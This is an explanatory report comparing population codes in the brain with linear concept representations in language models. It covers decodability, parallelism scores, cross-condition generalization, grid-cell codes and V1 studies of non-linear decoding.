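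Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, in very wide networks with two yes/no concepts arranged symmetrically, passing the weighted sums through a ReLU or an S-shaped curve either moves the parallelism score towards 0 or leaves it unchanged. So the operation that makes a tangled variable decodable tends to make any existing direction less consistent.

### Are the directions more consistent in IT?

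The evidence most relevant to linear concepts comes from a reanalysis of the Majaj recordings. Yang and colleagues used the public version of the data, with 88 V4 sites and 168 IT sites, to test their theory of learning, which predicts that concept directions become more consistent in deeper stages.

Yang and colleagues sorted four of the eight categories by two properties. Fruits and animals are natural, while boats and tables are man-made. Animals and tables have limbs (a table's are its legs), while boats and fruits don't. The direction for limbs can be computed among man-made things, as the average activity for tables minus that for boats, or among natural things, as the average for animals minus that for fruits. The parallelism score compares these two directions. To compare IT with V4 fairly, the researchers repeatedly drew 88 IT sites at random to match the 88 in V4.

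The score was higher in IT by 0.676 for limbs and by 0.682 for naturalness, and both gaps were clearly larger than chance would produce. Decoders fitted in one context and tested in the other gave the same ordering:

| Concept | Transfer accuracy in V4 | Transfer accuracy in IT |
|---|---|---|
| Has limbs | 37% | 60% |
| Is natural | 39% | 66% |

The gaps between IT and V4 are large, but guessing would give 50%, so the accuracies in IT are modest and those in V4 are worse than guessing. A decoder does worse than guessing when the direction it learned in one context points roughly the opposite way in the other. The V4 scores were therefore probably negative. If so, gaps of 0.68 would mean that the IT scores were below 0.68.

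The two results are also less independent than they look. Call the average of the two limb directions *s*, and half the difference between them *i*. The directions are then *s* − *i* and *s* + *i*, and their dot product is |*s*|² − |*i*|², which is negative whenever *i* is longer than *s*. Here *i* is half of (animals + boats − fruits − tables), and doing the same for naturalness gives the same *i*. So one odd grouping, animals and boats against fruits and tables, lowers both scores. V4 may respond strongly to some visual property, perhaps outline, that happens to sort the categories this way. The reanalysis supports the claim that this grouping matters less in IT, relative to the properties a person would name. That is a step towards linear concepts, but the evidence comes from four categories and two monkeys, and most of the V4 sites came from one monkey.

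### What this predicts for a language model

If the untangling account also applies to language models, a linear probe should recover a variable better at deeper layers, as long as the variable is tangled in the input and the model needs it for its output. The account gives us less reason to expect the model to represent the variable as a direction, because a linear probe can recover a variable that isn't represented that way.

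*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) tested the first prediction with a method from computational neuroscience that relates the shape of manifolds to how easily flat boundaries separate them. In BERT, RoBERTa, GPT and other models of the time, the manifold for each part of speech, such as nouns, became easier to separate from the others in deeper layers. The effect was strongest for ambiguous cases, including words that can be more than one part of speech. The manifolds shrank, took up fewer dimensions and became less correlated with each other.

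Later work on larger models doesn't show a steady rise. Lee and colleagues found that probing and steering (adding a concept's direction to the activity to change the output) usually work best in the middle layers:

- For sentiment and toxic language, both peak in the middle and decline towards the end.
- For the times and places that a text mentions, probes stop improving about halfway through the network.
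- For hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, one study of a 28-layer model got the best results at layer 15.
- In the seven-layer Othello network, the near-perfect probes for the current player's stones read layer 4.

Existing theory covers only the last layer, because the main proofs that training produces linear concepts rely on the final map from activity to word scores. But Lee and colleagues note that the non-linear codes researchers have found, such as spirals for numbers, were most often in the last layer. They list this mismatch between theory and evidence as an open problem.

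Yang and colleagues tested 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, in the last layer of the small version of Google's Gemma 4, using 80 word pairs for each concept. Probes fitted to half the pairs sorted the words in the other half by language with 94% accuracy on average, but the average cosine between the directions of different word pairs was only 0.21. Individual word pairs carry a lot of variation that averaging over many images removes in the monkey data, so this cosine isn't comparable with the scores from IT. The results still suggest that probes can do very well at the last layer without relying much on a shared direction.

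The middle-layer peak probably doesn't weaken the untangling account much, because IT is not the brain's last stage. The motor neurons that drive the muscles come last, and nobody expects to decode a face best from those. By the last layer a language model has to rank next words, and it may no longer need the sentiment or truthfulness of the text in a form that a probe can easily find. On this reading, the middle layers correspond to IT and the final layers to the route from IT to action. Steering also works best in the middle for a separate reason, which is that few layers remain to act on a vector added near the end.

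If the account allows decodability to rise, peak and fall, with the peak at any depth, it predicts much less than it seemed to, and a peak at layer 15 is hardly evidence for it. We can't tell from the visual data where the peak should fall, because Majaj and colleagues recorded from two areas, both of which come before any decision.

### Words arrive partly untangled

Vision and language also start from very different inputs. A pixel's brightness depends on the object, its pose, the lighting and the background all at once. A language model receives tokens, and its first step gives each distinct token its own vector. "Cat" and "dog" therefore already have different vectors before the first layer, while the ventral stream takes several stages to solve a similar problem.

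The properties that remain tangled in language depend on how words combine. Consider "good", "not bad", "bad" and "not good". Suppose a model stored each phrase as the sum of its words' vectors. The two positive phrases would add up to good + not + bad, and so would the two negative ones, so no weighted sum of a phrase vector's entries could recover whether the phrase is positive. The model has to compute something non-linear first, as the cortex does for objects. The 2020 result on ambiguous words is consistent with this, since the gains were largest where the word alone did not determine the answer.

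The analogy with vision should be strongest for concepts that depend on context, such as the sentiment of a sentence or who did what to whom. It provides little evidence about concepts that a single word reveals, since their linear decodability in a late layer may just be left over from the input.

Yang and colleagues studied DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They measured the direction from spheres to cubes among red objects and among blue ones, and the two directions became more consistent with each other with depth across the model's 24 layers. A transformer that starts from pixels can therefore show something like the pattern in visual cortex. This is a rough check on whether the input makes the difference, but it suggests that the transformer architecture does not cause the middle-layer peak in language models.

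The choice of object categories matters too, because neuroscientists tested IT on the variable it most plausibly exists to supply. Damage to the ventral stream impairs object recognition. Research on artificial networks in the 2010s also focused on object categories. Yamins, Hong and colleagues, in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, searched for a network that matched people at categorizing objects, and found that it predicted responses in V4 and IT well without being fitted to neural data. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 models and found that those better at categorization were more similar to IT. Both results suggest that IT's format is linked to the task of categorizing objects. DINOv3 shows that explicit labels aren't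 necessary, but a language model is trained to predict the next word, and hardly anyone would describe truthfulness or political leaning as its target.

### Untangled for which variable?

Whether the retina is tangled and IT is not depends on what one wants to read from them. In *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, Marre, Botella-Soler and colleagues (2015) recorded from salamander and guinea pig retinas while a dark bar moved randomly over a grey background. Their linear decoder estimated the bar's position by adding up a short response curve for every spike from each cell. With 140 guinea pig cells, the estimated position correlated at 0.95 with the true one, and the error was about 0.15 degrees of visual angle. In the salamander, the error at the middle of the bar's range was smaller than the spacing between cone cells, at least for movements of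 moderate speed.

The bar's position was linearly decodable from all the cells together, even though they formed no obvious map of it. Marre and colleagues had expected a hill of activity to follow the bar across the retina, but in the salamander the location of the peak had a correlation of only 0.06 with the bar's position. Most cells fired sparsely and in different patterns.

A bar on a plain background is an easy case, since nothing else in the image changes. A linear decoder could also read the orientation from Gáspár and colleagues' voltages as long as the phase stayed fixed, and V4 did better than people when the objects hardly moved. Whether a variable counts as tangled depends on what else varies with it, so a probe may succeed on a narrow set of sentences because little else varies among them. Different variables can also become easier or harder to read at different depths. The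 identity of the current word, for example, should be easiest to read in a language model's first layers, and there is no obvious reason for it to stay in that form once the model has predicted the next word.

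## What do codes that generalize across contexts in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex add?

Most of the evidence from visual cortex concerns what a linear decoder can recover, and this evidence is weakest when an experiment has few conditions and many neurons. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 explains why. If a space with *N* axes contains at most *N* + 1 points in no special arrangement (no three on one line, for example), a weighted sum with a threshold can divide them into two groups in every possible way. With more points, it can make a smaller share of the possible divisions. For eight points in three dimensions, the share is exactly half, 128 out of 256.

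The four pictures follow the same rule. The red-square unit added a third axis, which raised the number of possible divisions from 14 to all 16.

A typical experiment has about eight conditions and records a few hundred neurons in each brain area. If the average responses had no special arrangement and the neurons had no noise, a linear decoder would need only seven neurons to split the eight conditions into any two groups. So when a decoder recovers a variable from 400 neurons, we mainly learn that noise did not blur the conditions together.

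### Four random points

Suppose each of the four pictures produces a random pattern of activity across 1,000 neurons, and the four patterns have the same length. Random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the direction from red circle to red square and the direction from blue circle to blue square will usually be within a few hundredths of 0. A decoder fitted to all four pictures can still divide them in any way, including red circle and blue square against the other two.

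A shape decoder fitted only to the red pictures uses the red square's vector minus the red circle's as its weights, with a threshold of 0. In a random code, the blue square and the blue circle are each equally likely to fall on either side of that threshold. The decoder therefore gets both blue pictures right in a quarter of random codes, which is perfect transfer by luck. It gets both wrong in another quarter, and in the remaining half it calls them the same shape and scores 50%. Although the average is 50%, researchers who measure transfer in a real brain area have to work out how much transfer luck alone could produce.

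### Two measures of a shared direction

The two measures behind this evidence come from Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. One of them, cross-condition generalization, is the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions not used to fit it. When eight conditions divide four against four, they fit the decoder to three conditions from each side, test it on the remaining two, and average the accuracy over all 16 such splits. They compare the result with codes in which they moved the average response to each condition to a random position.

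To compute the parallelism score, they pair each condition on one side with a condition on the other and subtract, which gives four difference vectors. They average the six cosines between these vectors, repeat this for all 24 pairings, and keep the highest average. Keeping the highest raises the score even for a random code, so they compare the result with scores from shuffled trials.

The parallelism score also connects these recordings to language models. There, a concept is formally defined as linear if changing it alone always moves the activity by a positive multiple of one fixed vector, which amounts to a parallelism score of 1. Yang and colleagues prove this by scaling the shape direction among red pictures and the one among blue pictures to length 1. The squared distance between the scaled directions is then 2(1 − α), where α is the parallelism score. This distance is 0 only if α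 is 1, in which case the original directions can differ only in length.

This definition requires α to be positive. If α were −1, the two directions would lie on the same line but point opposite ways, so the vector that turns a red circle into a red square would turn a blue square into a blue circle.

Neuroscientists' scores are a looser test than the formal definition. They are computed from averages over many trials, whereas the definition must hold for every pair of inputs. Bernardi and colleagues also use whichever pairing scores highest, whereas the definition allows only pairs that differ in nothing but the concept.

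### From an angle to an error rate

Yang and colleagues also work out how often a probe will fail in a new context. Suppose someone fits a shape probe to red pictures, so that it points along the red shape direction, and tests it on blue ones. Let *d* be the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle. Only a fraction α of that distance lies along the probe, so the two averages land α*d*/2 on either side of their midpoint. If individual blue pictures scatter around these averages in a bell curve with standard deviation σ along the probe, then

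error ≈ Φ(−(*d*/2σ)·α),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The ratio *d*/2σ measures how clearly the blue shapes differ, and α measures how well the probe's direction carries over.

| Parallelism score α | Error if *d*/2σ = 2 | Error if *d*/2σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 11% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 99.4% |

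With clean signals, a probe can transfer almost perfectly between directions that are 60 degrees apart (a score of 0.5), so good transfer doesn't mean the concept is linear in the strict sense. Mediocre transfer is also ambiguous. The formula gives an accuracy of 73% for perfectly parallel directions with a ratio of 0.61, and also for a score of about 0.3 with a ratio of 2.

The formula also assumes that the threshold sits at the midpoint of the blue pictures, which someone who had seen only red ones would not know. In the slanted code from the start of this report, the shape direction is the same for both colours, so the score is 1. But the first number is 2 for the red square and 0 for the red circle, while it is 0 for the blue square and −2 for the blue circle. A probe that reads the first number, with its threshold at 1, halfway between the red pictures, classifies both blue pictures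 as circles and is right half the time. Moving the threshold to −1 lets it classify both blue pictures correctly.

Bernardi and colleagues warn about this case, and about noise whose shape tilts the fitted decoder away from the line between the averages. Their transfer test keeps the decoder's threshold fixed, so a variable passes only if the other variables don't shift the activity far along its direction. In this respect the test is stricter than the definition of a linear concept, although a variable can pass it when its directions in different contexts are only roughly parallel.

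### Two monkeys and a rule that flips

Bernardi and colleagues trained two macaques on a task with a hidden rule. The monkey held down a button, looked at one of four familiar fractal images, and then had to release the button or keep holding it. For two of the images, the correct action earned a liquid reward. For the other two it earned nothing, but a mistake led to a pause and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials the rule changed without warning, reversing the correct action for all four images and changing the reward for two of them.

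Each set of rules is a context. Within a context, the four images covered every combination of action and reward, so the two contexts made eight conditions. The researchers excluded the tenth of trials on which a coloured frame could reveal the context. On the rest, the monkey had to infer the context from recent events.

The monkeys did infer it. Right after a switch they did worse than chance on the first image, because they were still following the old rule. But they did better than chance on the other three images the first time each appeared, before they could have relearned it.

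The recordings covered 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). Only a few of these were recorded at the same time, so each activity vector combines neurons from different sessions. This discards any fluctuations that neurons share.

Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, three of which correspond to context, value (whether a reward followed) and action. Bernardi and colleagues tested all 35 in each of two 900-millisecond windows. Testing every split makes it less likely that they found only what they were looking for. The first window ended before neurons could respond to the new image, so its conditions are those of the previous trial. The second began 100 milliseconds after the image appeared.

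| Variable | Window | Hippocampus | DLPFC | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Before the image | Generalized | Generalized | Generalized |
| Value | Before the image | Generalized | Generalized | Generalized |
| Action | Before the image | Did not | Generalized | Generalized |
| Context | After the image | Generalized | Did not | Only weakly |
| Value | After the image | Generalized | Generalized | Generalized |
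| Action | After the image | Generalized | Generalized | Generalized |

Linear decoders could recover most of the 35 divisions in the earlier window and nearly all of them in the later one, but only a few of the divisions generalized. After the image appeared, a decoder could recover context from DLPFC with about 90% accuracy, but it did no better than guessing on conditions it had not been fitted to. In ACC just before the image appeared, context was about as easy to decode, and the decoder was about 80% accurate on new conditions. Decoding accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

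### Shared directions inside a code that is not a box

If the activity in each condition were simply the sum of a context direction, a value direction and an action direction, the eight average responses would form the corners of a box, slanted if the directions were not perpendicular. There are 35 ways to split these corners into two groups of four, and even without noise a linear decoder could perfectly separate the groups in only 7 of them. Three of these splits are by context, value and action. The other four are by whether a condition has at least two of three properties, such as context 1, rewarded and release.

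Bernardi and colleagues simulated boxes with perpendicular sides, adding noise and adjusting the lengths of the sides until context, value and action generalized as well as they did in the recordings. They then averaged the accuracy of ordinary linear decoding over all 35 divisions, which they call shattering dimensionality. In the recorded neurons, the average was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image and 0.88 or 0.89 after it, higher than in every simulated box in all three areas.

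So the recordings that give the best evidence for shared directions in the brain are also evidence against a code made up only of those directions. The code with the added red-square unit is a small example of the same pattern, since it allowed every division and kept a parallelism score of 0.89 for shape. The monkeys' neural code also contained more than the main directions, which stayed roughly parallel. Few of the neurons responded to only one variable, so the directions were spread across the population and did not line up with single cells.

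Bernardi and colleagues also applied the measures to a small artificial network whose important variables they knew. It learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are again 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups. Linear decoders could recover all 35 splits from the network's last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96, but only the two that the network had to report generalized above chance. This suggests that the measures detect the variables they are meant to detect, though it doesn't explain why training would favour such variables.

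It is less clear whether the monkeys used the shared direction for context. On trials where the monkey made a mistake, the decoder's transfer for context was lower by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in the two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding of context also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but not significantly, so Bernardi and colleagues tie performance to the geometry of the code. In the prefrontal areas, though, this drop was nearly as large as the drop in transfer, and it missed significance because the estimates were about three times as uncertain. The result links shared directions to correct choices, but it doesn't show that they matter more than decodability does.

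### Context, image and action cannot all have parallel directions

The shared context direction in DLPFC disappeared just when the monkey needed to use the context. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the decision requires context and image to mix non-linearly, and they suspect this mixing is the cause, but they had too little data to examine the very short interval in which the decision forms. The structure of the task also suggests why a context direction might disappear.

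Let A and B be the images that call for a release in context 1 and a hold in context 2, and let C and D be the opposite pair. The correct action then depends on the context and the image pair just as "red square or blue circle" depends on shape and colour. Leaving reward aside, suppose that a population has one axis for context, one for image pair and one for action, each with activity +1 or −1:

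| Condition | Context axis | Image-pair axis | Action axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, A or B | +1 | +1 | +1 (release) |
| Context 1, C or D | +1 | −1 | −1 (hold) |
| Context 2, A or B | −1 | +1 | −1 (hold) |
| Context 2, C or D | −1 | −1 | +1 (release) |

Subtracting context 2 from context 1 gives (2, 0, 2) for images A and B, and (2, 0, −2) for C and D. These are perpendicular, so the score is 0. The score is also 0 when conditions are matched by action, and the same is true for the other two variables. All three variables are perfectly decodable and each has its own axis, but none has a coding direction that stays parallel across conditions. Under the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, this code would still be linear, because the activity is a sum of three feature directions. The two definitions give different results because changing the context here always changes the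 image or the action too.

If the three signals have different strengths, the score for context is positive only when context is stronger than at least one of the other two. The weakest signal therefore never scores above 0, so at most two of the three variables can have roughly parallel directions at once. Before the image appears, neurons carry no information about which image is coming, so context and action can both score well. Once it appears, the image signal may become stronger than the context signal, and context then loses its shared direction even if its signal is as strong as before. That matches the pattern in DLPFC, but it doesn't rule out the mixing that Bernardi and colleagues suspect.

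### People who worked out the rule

Courellis and colleagues (2024) gave a similar task to 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for seizure monitoring. *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's summary, describes recordings of more than 3,000 neurons in six areas, including the hippocampus, the amygdala and the medial frontal cortex. Each image's correct response (left or right) and reward (5 or 25 cents) depended on a hidden context.

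When patients could infer the new rules after a switch, the hippocampus encoded context and image in a form that generalized across conditions. The team did not find this in the other five areas, or in sessions where the patient failed to make the inference. In the monkeys, context also generalized in the prefrontal areas. This difference could be due to practice, since the monkeys had a great deal of it before recording began, while the patients learned the task during their hospital stay.

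The geometry appeared whether patients worked out the rules by trial and error or had them explained. This detail is the most relevant to language models, because it means a brain can arrange its activity this way within a session, from words alone. However, the study compared patients who succeeded at the inference with patients who did not, so we can't tell whether the geometry produced the inference or accompanied it.

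### A decoder that transfers backwards

In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied spatial position rather than hidden rules. They recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase fleeing squares, called prey, around a screen. When there were two prey, the patient chose which to pursue. The researchers fitted a linear decoder to tell left from right for one object, then tested it on another.

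| Fitted to the position of | Tested on the position of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own avatar | The chosen prey | 73% |
| The patient's own avatar | The other prey | 32% |
| The chosen prey | The other prey | 26% |
| The patient's gaze | The avatar | 79% |
| The patient's gaze | The chosen prey | 62% |
| The patient's gaze | The other prey | 44%, no better than chance |

Chericoni and colleagues count the 32% and 26% as generalization because both differ reliably from chance and the code for the other prey looks like a reversed copy. By the definition people use for language models, both results are failures to generalize, because a negative score means that the vector for "further left" has the opposite effect when the object changes.

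The maps for different objects in the hippocampus were also largely separate. Ten patterns of activity that captured 71% of the variation in the map for the avatar captured only 12% of the variation in the map for the chosen prey. But a fitted matrix could predict the map for the other prey from the map for the chosen prey (*R*² = 0.92, or 0.85 on held-out conditions). A matrix can flip a direction, so even when it relates two maps almost perfectly, a decoder trained on one can give reversed predictions on the other. When neuroscientists describe codes as "linearly related", they may mean only that a matrix relates them, which is a weaker property than a decoder working on both.

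The positions in this game also depend on each other. The avatar follows the chosen prey, both prey flee from the avatar, and people mostly look at the avatar or the prey they are chasing. Chericoni and colleagues fitted each neuron's response to all the positions at once to separate their effects. Any remaining dependence would bias the results towards what they found, which was good transfer to the chosen prey and reversed transfer to the other one. They had too little data to test the predator that appeared in some sessions.

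### The same task in a language model

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) turned the patients' task into text. The stimuli were made-up words such as "baf" and "teq", the model answered "left" or "right", and a correct answer earned $25 or $5. The prompt contained the whole history of trials, and the rules reversed without notice. A session counted as showing inference if accuracy on the trial right after the first error was above chance. In those sessions, accuracy on that trial was more than 90% for people and about 80% for language models.

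Far fewer of the models' sessions passed than people's. But among the open models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the share that passed rose steeply with model size, so the gap is probably weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

For the open models, Zeng and Wang recorded the residual stream just before each answer and grouped the trials into eight conditions. They then computed decoding accuracy, cross-condition generalization and the parallelism score for all 35 ways of dividing the conditions into two groups of four. In sessions with inference, the geometry resembled the one in the human hippocampus. This geometry appeared mainly in the middle and higher layers, while the lower layers already encoded the identity of the made-up word.

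Retraining the models with an extra loss term that pushed the higher layers towards this geometry made sessions with inference 2.7 times as common. Nobody can do this experiment in a monkey, and it is better evidence that the geometry helps than anything in the brain recordings. But the loss term presumably requires a label for each trial's context, so the model may be learning the hidden variable itself as well as how to represent it.

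A prediction of this result based only on the brain studies would have been correct. But one successful prediction on the same task provides little evidence about concepts that no experimenter designed.

### How much carries over

The best reason to extend these findings to language models is that models, like animals, must handle new combinations of familiar properties, and this reason doesn't depend on neurons. Ten two-valued properties make 1,024 combinations, more than an animal can practise. If each property has one fixed direction, a unit that learns to respond to it in some combinations will respond correctly in the rest. The problem is larger for language models, since nearly every paragraph they process is new.

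However, a system can generalize without parallel directions. Bernardi and colleagues accept that a monkey could solve their task with a large look-up table of trial sequences and no explicit knowledge of context. Their transfer test also measures how well the decoder generalizes, rather than the monkeys. All eight conditions were familiar to the monkeys, so the recordings don't show that a shared direction helped an animal with anything new. To check this, they propose teaching the monkey a new cue for three of the four conditions in each context and seeing whether it applies the cue to the fourth.

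The studies also tested few concepts, and each of them (context, value, action, and left versus right) had only two values. The monkeys were trained on theirs for a long time, and the patients did tasks built around the variables being measured. Even then, most of the distinctions that a decoder could recover in the monkeys did not generalize. If language models are similar, we should expect shared directions for variables that the model has to apply in the same way across many combinations of other things, but not for every distinction that a probe can find.

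The limit on the monkeys' task applies to language as well. For each of the phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", a model might store whether it contains "not", whether the adjective is positive, and whether the phrase as a whole is positive. Any two of these determine the third, just as context and image determine the action. At any one layer, at most two of the three can have a parallelism score above 0 across the four phrases, however the model was trained. If the presence of "not" and the sentiment of the whole phrase both have consistent directions there, the adjective's own sentiment can't have one.

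## Do brains also use codes that a weighted sum cannot read?

Brains keep some information in forms that no weighted sum can recover. The best-understood example is how a rat's brain stores the rat's location. In the entorhinal cortex, an area that feeds the hippocampus, neurons called grid cells each fire at many spots on the floor, and each cell's spots form a regular triangular lattice. Grid cells come in groups called modules, whose cells have lattices with the same spacing and differ only in how far those lattices are shifted. You can't tell where the rat is from a single grid cell, because it fires in so many places. Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) analysed how precisely modules with different spacings can together identify one location.

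### Twelve positions from seven units

Suppose a rat runs along a track with positions numbered 0 to 11. One module has three units and repeats every three positions, so its first unit is active at 0, 3, 6 and 9. Another has four units and repeats every four positions. Exactly one unit in each module is active at a time. A module's phase is the number of its active unit, counting from 0, and equals the remainder when the position is divided by 3 or by 4. Each of the 12 positions has a different pair of phases, so seven units are enough to identify the position.

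But no weighted sum of the seven units gives the position. Positions 0 and 4 have the same phase in the four-unit module but phases 0 and 1 in the three-unit module, so the three-unit module's weight for phase 1 must be 4 higher than its weight for phase 0. Positions 9 and 1 also share a phase in the four-unit module and have phases 0 and 1 in the three-unit module, so the same weight would have to be 8 lower than the weight for phase 0.

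| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase, period 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Phase, period 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Best weighted sum for all positions | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Weighted sum fitted to positions 0–5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | −6 | 7 | 8 | −3 | −2 | 11 |

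The best weighted sum for the whole track explains only 16% of the variance in position, and it places position 3 further along than position 9. On the first half of the track (positions 0 to 5), however, weights of 0, 4 and 8 on the first module and 0, −3, −6 and 3 on the second give the exact position. The same weights are off by 12 at positions 6, 9 and 10. Someone who recorded the rat only on the first half would conclude that the code was linear.

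Even with a threshold, no weighted sum can tell which half of the track the rat is on, because positions 0 and 5 (first half) and 8 and 9 (second half) have the same arrangement as the four pictures, with "first half" in the role of "red square or blue circle". *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* (Yim, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how many divisions of the positions a weighted sum with a threshold can make with two modules. For periods of 3 and 4, it can make 1,066 of the 4,096 possible divisions. The paper also proves that, with these periods, it can make every possible division of six neighbouring positions, but not of seven.

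### What the brain might gain from it

Each new module adds only its own units but multiplies the number of positions that the code can distinguish. Sreenivasan and Fiete compared the grid code with an ordinary code that has the same number of neurons, each firing around one place. For a range of 300 metres, 12 modules and other values they considered realistic for a rat, the grid code's errors were about a hundredth as large.

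Some of the advantage comes from leaving most phase combinations unused. If the rat only ever visited positions 0, 1 and 2, the two phases would always be equal, so a mismatch would reveal an error. If every combination were in use, an error in one phase at position 0 could make the code indicate position 4. *Optimal configurations of spatial scale for grid cell firing under noise* reports simulations with both small errors and rarer, much larger ones that placed the rat's estimated position on the wrong part of the track.

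The code is also simple to update. When the rat moves one step to the right, each module moves on to its next unit, so the same matrix turns the activity at any position into the activity at the next. This update is linear in the mathematical sense, but it does not add the same vector each time. The cosine between the changes from two consecutive steps is −0.5, and after 12 steps the activity returns to its starting pattern.

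### How place cells make position readable

Place cells in the hippocampus usually fire in only one part of a small environment. In Sreenivasan and Fiete's model, each cell in a layer of similar cells takes a weighted sum of its grid-cell inputs. The most active cell indicates the position almost as accurately as the best possible statistical estimate. On the 12-position track, a unit with weights of 1 on phase 1 of the first module and phase 3 of the second, and a threshold of 1.5, is active only at position 7. With twelve such units, one for each position, a second weighted sum gives the position exactly.

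This readout takes many neurons. For the 300-metre range, Sreenivasan and Fiete simulated 600 grid cells and 3,000 readout cells. They also compared the grid code with an ordinary code given extra neurons to match the readout layer. In that comparison, the grid code's exponential advantage disappears as modules are added. Over 300 metres, though, with a realistic 1,000 to 10,000 neurons per module, its errors would still be a fortieth or a fiftieth as large as the ordinary code's.

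Like the code with one unit per picture, place cells make position linearly decodable without representing it as a direction. The hippocampus therefore reformats position roughly as the untangling argument predicts, but position still isn't a linear concept there.

### The torus

On an open floor, a module has two phases, one along each of two axes of the lattice, and each repeats after a full period. The possible states of a module should therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) measured this part of the code directly in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*. They recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules. They then grew a ball around each recorded activity vector until the balls merged, and counted the holes that lasted longest. A torus has one connected piece, two different loops and one enclosed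 cavity, and all six modules showed this pattern when the rats explored an open box.

The torus persisted on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the lattices of individual cells. It also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, so it doesn't depend on the rat moving through a room. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that neural oscillations play a key role in whether the torus appears in the data.

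Gardner and colleagues analysed each module separately, because analysing several together would have taken even more cells. A flat boundary can cut off a patch of one module's states, so a torus alone doesn't make position unreadable by a weighted sum. The difficulty comes from combining modules with different periods. The evidence for that is mostly theory, along with recordings showing that the modules have different spacings.

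### A signal that cancels in the average

In V1, different images of the same thing can push a neuron's response in opposite directions, as with Gáspár and colleagues' stripes. In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) asked whether monkeys use signals that disappear when responses are averaged but remain when the responses are squared first.

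Two macaques saw striped patterns whose tilt was drawn from one of two bell curves, both centred on 0 degrees. The narrow curve had a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the wide one 15. The monkeys reported which curve the tilt came from by choosing one of two coloured targets. The best rule is to answer "wide" when the tilt is more than about 5.5 degrees in either direction, which is right 82% of the time. If a neuron's response rose in proportion to the tilt, its average response would be the same for both curves, but the average of the squared response would be larger for the wide one.

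The researchers recorded from 95 sites in V1 and had to infer what later areas did with the signals. According to their theory, if an animal uses its information as well as possible, the more informative a signal is, the more it should correlate with the animal's choices. Among trials of the same category, this correlation should equal the signal's d′ divided by the animal's d′. For example, a signal with a fifth of the animal's d′ should have a correlation of 0.2 with the animal's choices.

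They tested this on each site's response, the square of that response, and the products of pairs of responses. They first removed the linear information from the squares and products.

| | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between predicted and measured values: responses | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Agreement: squares | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Agreement: products | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Estimated decoding efficiency (1 is optimal) | 0.75 | 0.96 |
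| Correct choices | 74% | 76% |

Then they shuffled the data by combining responses from different trials. The agreement stayed intact when the trials had nearly the same tilt, but fell to between 0.04 and 0.11 for squares and products when the tilts differed. So the useful non-linear signal came from the variation in tilt, and they found no sign in this analysis that the monkeys used patterns in the neurons' internal noise.

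The study doesn't show that the recorded neurons drove the choices. The tilt affects both V1 and the monkey's decision, so much of the agreement between them would appear if the monkey judged the tilt well from any source. V1 also contained some linear information about which curve the tilt came from. But the monkeys did the task nearly as well as the best rule allows, and squares and products of V1 activity carried information that a weighted sum could not extract, so the monkeys probably computed something non-linear from that activity.

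A linear decoder can recover tilt from V1 activity, at least close to a reference angle. The width of the curve depends on the squared tilt, so it is a non-linear function of the same activity. Similarly, grid cells encode the phase of each module linearly and position non-linearly.

### Curved but readable

Some population codes are curved but still fully readable by a linear decoder. If each neuron responds most strongly to a different head direction and its response falls off in a bell curve on either side, the activity vector traces a closed loop as the head turns. Researchers often study such loops with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the flat subspace that captures the most variance.

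De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated how many dimensions that subspace needs. For a loop, capturing 95% of the variance takes about 0.44/σ dimensions, where σ is the width of the bell-shaped tuning curve as a fraction of the full circle. That is about two dimensions for a σ of 0.2 and 44 for a σ of 0.01, although a single number gives the position on the loop in both cases. The number of dimensions grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a population broadly tuned to eight variables would need more than 600,000. These results come from proofs and simulations without noise, and noise would increase the numbers.

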